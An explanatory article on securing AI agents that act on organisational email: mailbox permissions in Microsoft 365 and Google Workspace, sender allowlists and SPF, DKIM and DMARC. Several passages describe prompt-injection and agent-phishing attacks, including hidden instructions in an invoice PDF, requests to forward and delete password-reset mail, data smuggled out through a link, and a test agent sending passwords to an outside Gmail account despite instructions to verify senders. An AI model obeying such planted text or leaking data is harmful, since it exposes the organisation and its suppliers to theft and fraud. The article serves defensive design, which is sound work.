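# Access control and allowlists for AI agents that act on organisational email

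## What changes when an AI agent is given access to organisational email?

An email agent is a language model connected to tools that search, read, draft, send or delete email. Language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, only produce text on their own, and the tools carry out the actions that text specifies. Organisations use email agents to sort incoming mail, answer routine enquiries, find old correspondence and process invoices. Some agents work in one employee's mailbox when that employee asks for something, while others monitor a shared mailbox all day, unattended.

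Access control determines who may do what with which resource. It used to be fairly simple for email because each mailbox belonged to a person or a small team, and the organisation could rely on their judgement for whatever the software did not check. An accounts clerk who received an odd request, for example, could ask a colleague about it. An agent in the same job may have all of the clerk's technical permissions, so whoever sets it up has to decide in advance which permissions it needs and when it must stop and wait for a person.

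The example here is a made-up company that owns the domain example.com (the part of an email address after the @ sign) and has 2,000 mailboxes. Its accounts-payable team, which pays suppliers' bills, uses an email agent on payables@example.com. One regular supplier writes from addresses at example.net.

### From an arriving message to a tool call

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides an email agent into three parts. The model interprets the request and the emails and selects the next step, without directly accessing the mailbox. The surrounding software, which developers call the framework or middleware, assembles the model's input, lists the available tools and carries out the model's tool calls. The mail service, such as Gmail, stores the messages and performs the actual operations.

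Suppose the supplier emails an invoice to payables@example.com. The mail service accepts and files the message, just as it would for a human reader. The framework checks for unread mail, fetches the message and pastes its text into a prompt, next to the developer's standing instructions and the list of tools. The model then generates a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool, such as one for creating a draft, and fills in the recipient, subject and body. The framework passes this request to the mail service along with a credential, the key that the company issued to the agent. If the credential covers the operation, the mail service performs it and returns a result. The framework adds the result to the prompt, and the model selects another step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents in general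 as models that call tools in a loop.

The framework can refuse a tool call, and the mail service can refuse an operation that the credential does not cover. Both refusals come from ordinary software applying fixed rules. The model's own choice is less predictable, because it depends on everything in the prompt at once. Wu and colleagues write the material available to the model at step *t* as

C_t = ⟨P_sys, I_u, M_t, Ω⟩

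Here P_sys is the developer's standing instructions, I_u is the user's current request, M_t is the mailbox content the agent has retrieved so far, and Ω is the set of tools. The model chooses its action based on all four. An outsider cannot change P_sys, I_u or Ω, but anyone who sends an email can write part of M_t.

Microsoft sells an agent similar to the one at example.com, with a cautious design that places most safeguards outside the model. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the agent watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the figures, looks for a matching supplier in the company's accounting records and drafts a purchase invoice. It picks up mail from anyone who writes to that mailbox, so Microsoft recommends keeping the address internal. Suppliers then send invoices to staff, who have the first chance to spot fraud before forwarding them. When the agent creates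 a record for a new supplier, the record stays blocked until somebody approves it, which in many companies means phoning the supplier's finance department first. Microsoft states in its *FAQ for Payables Agent* that the agent only creates drafts and never posts an invoice without explicit human approval.

### Why an inbox is a hard thing to hand over

Most systems inside a company take input only from people with an account, but an inbox takes input from anyone. Wu and colleagues consider an attacker who knows only the victim's email address and has no stolen password or access to the victim's computer or mail server. At example.com that address is public, because the company prints payables@example.com on its purchase orders.

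The payables mailbox is worth attacking because it holds bank details, contracts and years of correspondence about who approves which payment. An employee's personal work mailbox may also receive password resets. Most websites let users reset a forgotten password through a message to their registered email address, so whoever can read the mailbox can often take over the accounts that depend on it. Wu and colleagues call email the "root of trust for digital identity". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the example of a stranger who emails somebody's AI assistant and asks it to forward the owner's password-reset messages, then delete them from the inbox. The deletion removes the evidence that would have alerted the owner.

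The agent can also send mail that recipients have good reason to trust, since a message from payables@example.com does come from example.com. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) warns that a hijacked agent can write to colleagues from a trusted corporate account and so get past both technical filters and the readers' suspicion. Suppliers are exposed too, because a message from the payables address asking example.net to confirm its bank details would look like routine business.

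Human clerks work from the same inbox, and criminals have been fooling them for decades. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so it has other systems cap the refunds. That seems the right way to think about limiting damage, but the comparison is weaker on judgement. Varonis found that its test agent was good at recognising fake login pages but poor at noticing that a colleague's request was out of character, roughly the reverse of what one would expect from an experienced employee.

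### Prompt injection and agent phishing

Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in material the agent reads and that makes the agent follow the outsider's instructions. As a harmless example, suppose the supplier's PDF invoice contains a line of white text on a white background, asking any AI system that reads the page to end its summary with the word "pineapple". The clerk sees an ordinary invoice. If the agent's summary for the finance team ends in "pineapple", a line that nobody at example.com wrote or approved has changed what the agent did.

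This works because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers learned to stop that attack by passing user input through a separate channel, so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model has no such channel. Developers can label the email as data and train the model to give the label weight, which makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email but doesn't rule it out. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the flaw. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI has written much the same about its own products.

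An agent that ignored every instruction in what it reads would be much less useful, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. If the supplier's email asks for a purchase-order number in the reply, the finance team probably wants the agent to include one. On their account, whether a new instruction is a helpful adjustment or an attack depends on where it came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have little reliable information about where an instruction came from.

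In agent phishing, a false sender makes a plausible request and the agent grants it without checking who asked. The message needs no hidden text. Suppose an email signed with the finance manager's name reaches payables@example.com from a free webmail account and asks for the date of the office summer party. The agent looks up the date and replies. The real finance manager could have had that information, but the agent gave it to someone else. In the Varonis test, the request was for passwords and access keys, and the agent sent them to an outside Gmail account despite instructions to verify senders' identities.

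One difference between the two is how much it helps to verify the sender. If the phishing request had really come from the sender it claimed, it would have been legitimate, so a reliable identity check would have prevented the mistake. Such a check does not help much against the white text in the PDF, which would still be an attack on the agent even if the supplier's genuine mail server had delivered it, perhaps because someone had tampered with the supplier's invoice template.

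The distinction is not always clear. Varonis acknowledges that some of its own tests are hard to classify, since every request is a kind of instruction. OpenAI reports that the most effective injections it sees in practice increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false pretexts, more than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. The distinction still seems worth keeping for access control, because checking senders addresses one problem but leaves most of the other unsolved.

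### The lethal trifecta

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", also devised the most widely used test for when it becomes dangerous, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the agent to collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three conditions blocks this route.

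As users connect one tool after another, many agents accidentally gain access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An email agent can get all three from a single mailbox connection, through the stored mail, the incoming mail and the send function respectively. For example, an agent at payables@example.com that reads and answers suppliers' messages has all three from its first day.

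Removing the send function is not enough to close the third route. Christodorescu and colleagues recount an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' work email and files. A malicious message contained a hidden prompt. When the user asked for a summary, the prompt caused Copilot to search for sensitive information and encode it invisibly in a harmless-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker without Copilot sending an email. Willison argues more generally that any tool able to load an image or fetch a web page can send data out.

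The trifecta tests only for theft, and an email agent can do harm in other ways. The attacks that Wu and colleagues catalogue include one in which the agent deletes its owner's mail and another in which it gives its owner a false account of a message, such as a bill with a fraudulent payment link. Neither requires the agent to send anything out. The second may be the greater worry for a payables team, because its job is to act on the payment details in invoices.

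Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely, and he criticises products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Few businesses will follow that advice fully for email, where the whole job is often to read strangers' messages. David C takes a more workable rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A company would not let an outsider operate its privileged tools, so an agent reading that outsider's email should not be able to operate them either.

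### Four questions for access control

Applying that rule at example.com means settling four separate matters:

1. Which mailboxes can the agent reach?
2. Who may instruct it?
3. To whom may it write?
4. Which actions may it take alone?

The scope of the agent's credential limits how much a successful attack can expose. If the credential opens only payables@example.com, the attack exposes one mailbox. If an administrator took a shortcut and issued a credential for the whole company, the same attack exposes 2,000 mailboxes. Varonis would also vary the agent's access according to the source of the task, so that an email from a stranger never triggers a search of the customer database.

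Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses "principals" to mean those whose instructions a model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Third parties have interests that count, but they are not in charge. At example.com, the finance team are principals. The supplier at example.net is a third party, which must be able to send an invoice to the agent but should have no power to tell the agent what to do. In email, permission to reach an agent is easy to confuse with permission to direct it, because messages from principals and third parties arrive in the same inbox.

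The third question is whom the agent may email. Varonis suggests barring the agent from starting correspondence with any address it has not dealt with before, or requiring a person to approve the first message. A company can also keep an allowlist, which limits the agent to permitted recipients, and a similar list for senders.

The fourth change is in how much the agent does before a person checks its work. Anthropic lets administrators set each action in a connected service to "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked", so Claude could be allowed to search mail freely but not to send it. Many products require less supervision. Wu and colleagues examined 63 email-agent applications and managed to hijack all of them, and 57 of these ran without asking the user to confirm individual actions.

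A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another. An agent confined to payables@example.com can still mail the contents of that mailbox to a stranger if nothing restricts its recipients. Even a flawless list of approved senders will let through the PDF with its line of white text, because the supplier is on the list.

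## Whose identity does the agent use, and which mailboxes can it reach?

An email agent's credential belongs to an account, and that account determines which mailboxes the agent can open. Microsoft 365, the office suite that includes Outlook, stores accounts in a directory called Entra ID. Before an agent can fetch mail, Entra ID must issue it an access token, a temporary pass that identifies the account and lists permissions such as Mail.Read and Mail.Send.

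Microsoft distinguishes three access patterns. In delegated access, the agent acts as a signed-in person. In app-only access, it acts as an application with nobody signed in. With an agent user identity, it has its own directory account. The choice largely determines how many of example.com's mailboxes a hijacked agent could expose.

### Delegated access

Suppose Ana, a clerk at example.com, connects an AI assistant to her work account. She signs in to Microsoft, and the assistant receives a token to act on her behalf. Its reach is the overlap of two sets, as ad-cloud-sec's *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector* explains:

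effective access = (permissions granted to the app) ∩ (Ana's own rights)

If the app has only Mail.Read, it can't send from Ana's mailbox, although Ana can. If Ana can't open the chief executive's mailbox, neither can the assistant. To read shared mailboxes such as payables@example.com, the app also needs the Mail.Read.Shared permission. Anthropic requests it for Claude's Microsoft 365 connector, so Claude can search any shared mailbox Ana already has access to.

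According to ad-cloud-sec, an administrator's account doesn't give the assistant access to far more mail, because even the most powerful Entra ID role carries no automatic right to read other people's mailboxes. However, a SharePoint administrator who connects the same assistant may let it search documents across the whole company, so ad-cloud-sec recommends keeping administrators' accounts off the connector.

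Microsoft's label for delegated access, "ephemeral", fits only the access token, which typically lasts 60 to 90 minutes. The app normally also holds a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without involving Ana. Anthropic says the refresh token expires by default after 90 days of inactivity, so an assistant that checks her mail every morning could keep its access until Ana or an administrator revokes it.

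Microsoft's audit log records the user, time, operation and resource for each of the connector's requests, but intent is hard to infer from it. According to ad-cloud-sec, an administrator browsing a colleague's files through Claude looks the same in the logs as someone running a routine search. A hijacked assistant would also be hard to spot because its requests would appear under Ana's name. Outgoing mail is easier to trace because Anthropic adds a header marking messages as agent-initiated.

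A thief who copied the access token could access whatever Ana can, within the app's permissions, for about an hour. The refresh token would be more useful to the thief, though for many apps they would also need the app's own key to use it.

The company's sign-in rules don't fit this arrangement well. If Example.com accepts sign-ins only from its office network, for instance, the connector is blocked for everyone, because Claude's requests come from Anthropic's servers wherever Ana is. Anthropic suggests exempting its server addresses, but this removes the location check for all of the connector's traffic.

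### App-only access

An agent that watches payables@example.com all night has no obvious person to sign in for it. With Microsoft's app-only access, the application signs in with its own ID and a secret or certificate, and an administrator grants its permissions.

With app-only permissions, no individual user's rights limit the agent's access. The app-only version of Mail.Read lets the agent read every mailbox in the organisation. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* points out that the app-only version of Mail.Send lets an application send as any user, including the chief executive. Both versions have the same name, so Ana's assistant and the payables agent could both hold "Mail.Send" even though the assistant can send only as Ana and the payables agent can send as any of 2,000 people.

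The grant lasts until an administrator removes it, although the secret may expire sooner. The logs name the application but not the person using it, so if three clerks share the agent, example.com needs its own record of who asked for what. Anyone who steals the secret can reach every mailbox the grant covers without a password prompt or second sign-in step. This is the worst credential to lose of the three patterns, unless the company narrows the grant first.

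### Confining an application to one mailbox

Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365, has a feature called role-based access control for applications, which can limit the mailboxes an application can reach. An assignment combines the application, a role such as "Application Mail.Read", and a scope that defines the permitted mailboxes. The scope can be a filter on mailbox properties or an administrative unit, which is a set of accounts that administrators manage together. Without a scope, the role covers every mailbox.

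Office 365 for IT Pros gives the example of a script that emails reports about the health of Microsoft's services. Exchange grants the script's application "Application Mail.Send" over a scope that matches a single mailbox by display name, and the application has no Mail.Send permission in Entra ID. Before creating the scope, the administrator runs the scope's filter as a search to see which mailboxes it returns. This check is worth copying because two mailboxes can share a display name, and the filter would match both.

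The trap lies in what happens when Entra ID already holds a grant. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains that the two systems act independently and that their permissions add up. For any one permission *p*, the mailboxes an application can reach are

M(p) = E(p) ∪ X(p)

where E(p) is the set that Entra ID allows and X(p) is the set that Exchange allows. Say an administrator at example.com approved Mail.Read for the payables agent in Entra ID when installing it, and later added a Mail.Read assignment in Exchange, scoped to payables@example.com. E contains 2,000 mailboxes and X contains one of them. The union is still 2,000, so the new scope has changed nothing. Once the administrator removes Mail.Read from Entra ID, E is empty and the agent can read one mailbox.

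The tighter of two app-only grants does not limit the broader one, but an administrator used to delegated access can easily assume that it does. In delegated access, a second limit always narrows the result because the app gets only the overlap.

Application access policies, an older feature that Microsoft has replaced with the newer roles, restrict only the permissions granted in Entra ID. In one of Microsoft's examples, an old policy limits an application's Entra ID grant to a group containing mailbox A, while a new Exchange assignment allows every mailbox except A. Each rule is restrictive on its own, but together they let the application reach every mailbox. Grants are combined separately for each permission, however, so an application that may read mail only in mailbox A and calendars only in mailbox B can't perform an operation that needs both permissions on the same mailbox.

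To move an existing agent to the newer system without interrupting it, Microsoft advises creating the scoped assignment first, then removing the Entra ID consent, and then deleting the old policy. If an administrator stops after the first step, the agent will keep working but will also keep all its old access.

Microsoft provides a command that tests whether an application's Exchange permissions cover a given mailbox, but it ignores permissions granted in Entra ID. In the example above, it would report the chief executive's mailbox as out of scope while the agent could still read it. A better test is to have the agent's application request a message from a mailbox it shouldn't reach and confirm that the mail service refuses.

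That test has to wait until the change takes effect, which Microsoft says takes between 30 minutes and 2 hours because Exchange keeps a temporary copy of each application's permissions. The copy resets after 30 minutes if the application is idle, but can last 2 hours if it is active. Office 365 for IT Pros describes an assignment as effective immediately, but Microsoft's range is safer to plan around. For an agent that polls its mailbox every minute, a change is likely to take closer to 2 hours, so narrowing the agent's scope is a poor way to stop an attack in progress.

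### A directory account for the agent

An agent user identity gives the agent an account much like an employee's. The agent can have its own mailbox, such as payables-agent@example.com, and an entry in the company's address book. It has its own access rights, which cover whatever people share with it and whatever its groups can open.

These rights tend to grow. Microsoft calls them "persistent, accumulative", whereas an agent acting for a user gets access request by request. Microsoft also warns that, without guardrails, anyone who can interact with an agent with these rights may receive answers based on its full access.

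For example, the head of personnel forwards the agent a law firm's invoice, with a covering note about a confidential dispute with an employee. A week later, a clerk asks the agent what the company owes its lawyers. The agent has the note in its mailbox and may well mention the dispute, although the clerk could not have opened the original email. If suppliers can also write to the agent, it might reveal the dispute to them too. An assistant with delegated access would have searched only what the clerk was allowed to see.

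David C's rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the information, would prevent this. Microsoft does something similar in its Sales Development Agent, where software outside the model removes unrelated or sensitive deal data before the agent answers a customer. For agents that other companies build, Microsoft supplies signals such as sensitivity labels but doesn't enforce how the agent uses them, so the buyer has to ask the vendor about that. Microsoft also lets administrators restrict whether an agent's mailbox exchanges mail with outsiders, which would at least stop suppliers from emailing the agent.

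The account has no password that could be phished. Microsoft lets it authenticate only through a parent object, the agent identity, and bars it from privileged administrator roles. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* adds that the account is exempt from multi-factor authentication, the extra proof of identity people give at sign-in, because it has no phone or passkey.

A secret can still exist in the template from which each agent identity is created. Microsoft calls this template a blueprint, and it holds the credentials. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) notes that one stolen blueprint credential may affect every agent made from that blueprint. If example.com built its payables agent and its recruitment agent from the same blueprint, a single theft could expose both agents. Using separate blueprints would limit the exposure to one of them. For production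 systems, Microsoft recommends federated credentials, in which a platform the company already trusts confirms the agent's identity, so there is no long-lived secret to steal.

This pattern's main strength is logging. Microsoft records the account's activity as user events and marks them with a property that identifies an agent's user account. An email agent running as an ordinary application would be labelled "notAgentic", so a search of the logs for agents would miss it. Recipients benefit too, because mail from payables-agent@example.com doesn't appear to come from Ana.

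Much of this is new. EighTwOne's *Ignite 2026 Digest* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's November conference, reports that Autopilot, an assistant with its own mailbox, was starting to reach customers in an early-access programme. Sessions gave conflicting information about whether accounts for agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool, were already in preview or a month away. Microsoft (2026) reports more than 50 million agents registered in its management service since May and is extending Entra identities to agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. These identities don't automatically include a user account or mailbox, so an organisation has to create those separately.

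For the payables agent, app-only access confined to one mailbox seems the best fit. The agent can reach only that mailbox, even if colleagues share folders with it, and only an administrator can widen its access. An agent user identity makes more sense when colleagues need to find the agent and give it varied work, provided somebody regularly reviews the access it has accumulated. Delegated access suits an assistant that works for one person.

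### Mailbox access in Google Workspace

Google Workspace, Google's rival office suite, also attaches permissions to an app's token, under the name of scopes. Google sorts them by sensitivity, and the stricter classes require the app's developer to pass more review. These are the main ones for an email agent:

| Gmail scope | What it permits | Google's class |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Viewing labels and headers, but not message bodies | Restricted |
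| gmail.readonly | Viewing messages and settings | Restricted |
| gmail.send | Sending | Sensitive |
| gmail.compose | Managing drafts and sending | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Reading, composing and sending, without immediate permanent deletion | Restricted |
| mail.google.com | Full access, including immediate permanent deletion | Restricted |

"Restricted" is the strictest class, so Google treats reading mail as more sensitive than sending it. That ranking makes sense for protecting users' data, but it's a poor guide to how much harm a hijacked agent could do. Google's compose scope also permits sending, so if an agent only needed to write drafts for Ana, the framework would have to withhold the send tool. Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite allows drafting without sending.

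Google's nearest counterpart to organisation-wide app-only access is domain-wide delegation. A super administrator, the highest rank in Google Workspace, registers a service account (an account for software) and lists the scopes it may use. If the organisation has turned on multi-party approval, a second super administrator must agree. The software can then impersonate any user in the organisation without that user's consent. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* says that the software has access to all users' data.

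Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* explains that scopes restrict the types of data a service account can access but not which users it can impersonate. If example.com ran on Google Workspace and delegated gmail.readonly to its payables agent, the agent couldn't change calendars, but it could read the mail of all 2,000 users.

Google advises against domain-wide delegation wherever direct access or ordinary user consent would work. For the payables agent, the company could make payables@example.com a normal user account and sign in to it once to approve the agent. The token would then cover only that mailbox. Where a company can't avoid domain-wide delegation, Google recommends the fewest possible scopes, a separate cloud project for the service account and no downloadable keys. Scope changes can take up to 24 hours, but deleting the delegation stops dependent applications immediately,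 so deletion is better in an emergency.

### Agents that staff connect themselves

An employee can connect an agent to a work account without going through the IT department. They sign up for an assistant on the web, click a button to connect the account and accept the permissions the app requests, which gives the app delegated access.

Connections shared between agents can expose private information without an attacker. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Shane Mac, a software company's chief executive, set up an agent to report on his personal bank accounts. He told it to post only in a private group chat named "My Personal Exec Team", but it posted his balance and largest expenses in his company's "Exec-team" channel. The agent could reach that channel because Mac had connected the company's chat system to a different agent, and all his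 agents shared connections. If a work mailbox were connected in this way, an agent could post work email in a personal chat.

The organisation's consent settings determine whether such a click succeeds. Heaton quotes a Microsoft page saying that users can, by default, let an app into their mailbox. Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* is more detailed and lists a stricter current default for new organisations. Under that default, an administrator must approve an app before it can use Mail.Read, Mail.ReadWrite and many related permissions. Microsoft announced the change for third-party apps in *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) and extended it to more mailbox permissions from June 2026.

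The stricter default still leaves gaps:

- Consents that employees gave before the change remain valid, as Microsoft's *Upcoming secure-by-default changes for Exchange APIs* (2026) confirms. An assistant that Ana connected in early 2025 may still be reading her mail.
- Organisations that wrote their own consent policy keep it, however permissive it is.
- Employees can still approve certain popular mail programs, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird.
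- Mail.Send isn't on the published list. The default therefore seems to let an employee authorise an unknown app to send mail in their name, though not to read any.

Google's default is looser. Users can sign in to any third-party app unless an administrator changes the setting, and the app can request data from any service the administrator hasn't restricted. Administrators can restrict Gmail and then classify each app. A "Trusted" app can request access to every service, a "Specific Google data" app only to the scopes an administrator selects, and a "Limited" app only to unrestricted services. A "Blocked" app can't access any Google data. For an email agent, "Specific Google data" is usually the better choice, because a "Trusted" app could also access the user's files and calendar if the user agreed.

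Restricting Gmail also cuts off untrusted apps that staff have already connected, which Microsoft's change does not do. This closes existing security gaps but may break tools people rely on, so Heaton advises reviewing current connections first. He also opposes a total ban, arguing that people would forward work email to personal accounts instead. Microsoft and Google both give employees a legitimate alternative by letting them request an app.

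An administrator's approval can cover more people and permissions than the administrator intended. According to Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector*, one approval by a Global Administrator, the top role in Entra ID, covers the whole organisation. To let only the payables team connect, example.com must also turn on "Assignment required" for both of the connector's applications and list the permitted people. Anthropic notes that approving the permissions to send and change mail for the whole organisation makes write actions available to every user of the connector there, though administrators can still block individual tools. An administrator who revokes the sending permission and later repeats the approval, perhaps to fix an unrelated fault, restores that permission without a separate prompt.

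The approval also isn't tied to the company's Claude subscription. Once example.com has approved the connector, Ana could sign in to Claude with a personal account and connect her work mailbox to it. Her employer's settings in Claude wouldn't apply there, and the emails Claude retrieved would become part of her private chats.

Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes a setting that prevents this. A company on Claude's Enterprise plan first proves that it owns example.com. An owner of its Claude organisation, or someone with a suitable custom role, then turns on the restriction. After that, when anyone tries to connect Gmail, Microsoft 365 or another supported service using an example.com address, Anthropic checks whether their Claude account belongs to the company's organisation. If Ana tries this from her personal Claude account, the connection fails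 with a message telling her to use her work account.

The setting applies only to new connections, so anything Ana linked beforehand stays linked. If the outside service doesn't share the account's identity, Anthropic can't make the check and allows the connection. Staff can still connect a personal Gmail account to their work Claude account. Administrators receive no notice of blocked attempts. Anthropic presents the restriction as protection against accidents, not against an employee determined to move data out. The restriction also covers only Claude, so to stop other companies' assistants, example.com would need the consent controls in Entra ID or Google Workspace, which apply to every app that requests a token.

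## How does an allowlist decide whether a message may pass?

An inbound allowlist names the senders whose messages an agent may act on, and an outbound allowlist names the recipients it may write to. The outbound check is simpler because the framework has the recipient's exact address before it sends the message. For incoming mail, the software starts with only the sender's claim about who they are, so most of the inbound check consists of testing that claim.

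### The two sender addresses

Every email has two sender addresses. The From address is the one people see in their mail program. The envelope sender, which readers rarely see, is an address that the sending server gives the receiving server at delivery, mainly for returning undeliverable mail.

A message's From address and envelope sender can differ for good reasons. If the supplier at example.net sends invoices through an outside billing service, the From address may be billing@example.net while the envelope sender belongs to the billing service.

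Anyone can type anything into the From field. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current email authentication standard, describes the field as "trivially forged throughout the history of email". If the payables agent's inbound list checks only the From address, a stranger can pass without a password by writing the address of someone who is probably on the list, such as ana@example.com.

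### SPF, DKIM and alignment

Two older checks give the receiving server evidence that is harder to forge. Both rely on the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains, where normally only a domain's owner can publish records for it.

SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, tests the envelope sender. The owner of example.net publishes a record of the network addresses of the servers that may send its mail. When a message arrives with an envelope sender at example.net, the receiving server looks up that record and checks whether the connecting server's address is in it.

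With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs the message's content and some of its headers with a private key, and names the signing domain in the signature. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records and uses it to check the signature. A valid signature shows that a server with the domain's private key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.

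Neither SPF nor DKIM checks whether the domain it verifies matches the one in the From address. Suppose a stranger registers a domain, publishes a correct SPF record for it and sends a message with an envelope sender at that domain. SPF passes, and if the stranger signs the message with the domain's own key, DKIM passes too, even if the From address is ana@example.com. An allowlist that includes ana@example.com and requires only a matching From address and an SPF or DKIM pass would let this message through.

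DMARC, which stands for Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance, adds the missing comparison. The domain that SPF or DKIM verified has to match the domain in the From address, a condition called alignment. For a From domain *f* with a published DMARC record, a message passes if

org(d) = org(f) for at least one d in S ∪ K

S contains the envelope sender's domain if SPF passed and is otherwise empty. K contains the domain of every valid DKIM signature. The function org gives the organisational domain, the highest domain under the same control, so org(mail.example.com) is example.com. The stranger's message fails because the only verified domain is the stranger's own. The billing service's invoices pass if the service signs them with a key for example.net, even though the envelope sender doesn't align.

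This is "relaxed" alignment, the default. A domain owner can ask for "strict" alignment, in which the two domains must be identical, but Herr and Levine report that nearly all owners find the relaxed version sufficient. Relaxed alignment weakens allowlists because someone who controls a subdomain can send mail as the parent domain. If example.net lets a marketing contractor run the DNS for promo.example.net, the contractor can publish an SPF record there, write as billing@example.net and get a DMARC pass, and the receiving company can't see that anything is wrong.

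*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published the current version of DMARC on 20 May 2026 and moved it onto its formal standards track. The main technical change is in how a receiver finds the organisational domain. A receiver that mistook .co.uk for an organisation's domain would treat two unrelated firms with names ending in .co.uk as aligned. Receivers used to consult a separately maintained list of such endings, but they now query DNS for DMARC records at successively shorter versions of the name, with at most eight queries.

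### Reading the result

The receiving server usually records the results of its authentication checks in a header called Authentication-Results, which the agent's framework can read. The framework should trust only the header that the company's own mail service added, because an attacker can put a forged one with passing results in the message.

A DMARC result of "none" means that the From domain has no DMARC record, so the check didn't apply. It is easy to confuse with a policy of "none", which a domain owner publishes to request no special handling of mail that fails the check. Mail from a domain with that policy still passes or fails as usual. If a supplier has no DMARC record, example.com could ask it to publish one. Until then, the framework could accept the supplier's mail only if it has a valid DKIM signature from the supplier's exact domain.

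Domain owners can also publish a policy of "quarantine" or "reject" for mail that fails. Under the standard, a "reject" policy doesn't guarantee that forged mail from the domain will be blocked. Herr and Levine say that receivers must not reject a message solely because of such a policy, since forwarding and mailing lists can make genuine mail fail. Without other evidence, the receiver should treat the message as suspicious, which usually means putting it in the spam folder. Herr and Levine concede that many receivers reject such mail anyway.

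The framework should therefore check for a DMARC pass itself. It can be stricter than the mail service because a message withheld from the agent stays in the mailbox, where a clerk can review it. The framework also has to apply the test whenever the agent retrieves mail, not only when new mail arrives. Otherwise the agent might ignore a forged invoice when it arrives, then find it in the spam folder days later while searching for something else.

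The From field can contain several addresses, and if they belong to different domains, the ordinary DMARC procedure doesn't apply. An attacker could put a trusted address beside their own, hoping that the allowlist checks only the trusted one. Herr and Levine say most messages of this kind are abusive or unwanted, so refusing them all would block little legitimate mail. An inbound message therefore passes only if it has exactly one From address, DMARC passes for that address's domain, and the address matches an entry on the list.

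### What a pass vouches for

SPF, DKIM and DMARC authenticate domains, but Herr and Levine point out that these checks don't validate the part of an address before the @ sign. A pass on a message from billing@example.net shows that example.net authorised the use of its domain, but someone outside the billing department may have written the message.

An address entry for billing@example.net therefore depends on the supplier to stop its warehouse staff from sending mail as its billing department. Many mail services restrict this, but the supplier's settings may contain exceptions that example.com's administrators don't know about. An application at the supplier with Microsoft's unscoped, app-only Mail.Send permission could send as any user there, and its mail would probably pass all three checks. This dependence is one thing to consider when choosing between address entries and domain entries,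 which permit everyone at a domain.

A message can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC and still be dishonest, because the owner of a fraudulent domain can set up all three correctly. DMARC doesn't check the display name, the free text that mail programs show beside or instead of the address, so the framework should never match a list entry against it.

### Forged internal mail in Microsoft 365

Companies tend to trust mail from their own domain most, and a series of attacks that began in May 2025 exploited that trust. Varonis' *Ongoing Campaign Abuses Microsoft 365's Direct Send to Deliver Phishing Emails* (2025) reported that attackers had targeted more than 70 organisations, mostly in the United States, with messages that seemed to come from colleagues.

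Exchange Online's Direct Send feature lets office printers, scanners and older software deliver mail to a company's mailboxes without signing in. It accepts the company's own domain as the sender. According to Varonis, an outsider could also use it if they knew one valid recipient and the company's mail server name, which follows a predictable pattern. The messages Varonis examined were disguised as voicemail notices, and many appeared to come from the recipient's own address.

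Security companies disagree about what went wrong. Cisco Talos' *Reducing abuse of Microsoft 365 Exchange Online's Direct Send* argues that Direct Send lets messages escape SPF, DKIM and DMARC inspection. However, the headers that Varonis published show that the checks did run on at least one message. SPF and DMARC failed, and there was no DKIM signature. The problem in that case was that Exchange delivered the message despite a correct result.

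Microsoft's *Phishing actors exploit complex routing and misconfigurations to spoof domains* (2026) attributes this type of attack to weak anti-spoofing settings, not to Direct Send. The affected companies route their mail through another system, such as a third-party spam filter, before it reaches Microsoft 365. If the administrator hasn't configured that connection properly, Microsoft's spoof detection doesn't work correctly. Microsoft says companies whose incoming mail goes straight to Microsoft 365 aren't exposed.

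For an allowlist, it doesn't matter much who is right. None of the forged messages whose headers the two companies published passed DMARC, so a list that required a pass would have refused them all. A list that checked only the From address would have accepted any that used a permitted internal address.

One of Microsoft's cases closely resembles the payables agent's situation. The attackers put the accounting department's own address in both the To and From fields, with the chief executive's name as the display name. Below the request, they added an invented earlier exchange in which the chief executive appeared to discuss the payment. They attached an invoice for $9,860, a tax form and a letter supposedly from a bank. The message failed SPF, but the target company didn't enforce DMARC, and the message reached the inbox. An agent at payables@example.com that trusted everything from example.com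 would have had a complete and consistent set of documents to process.

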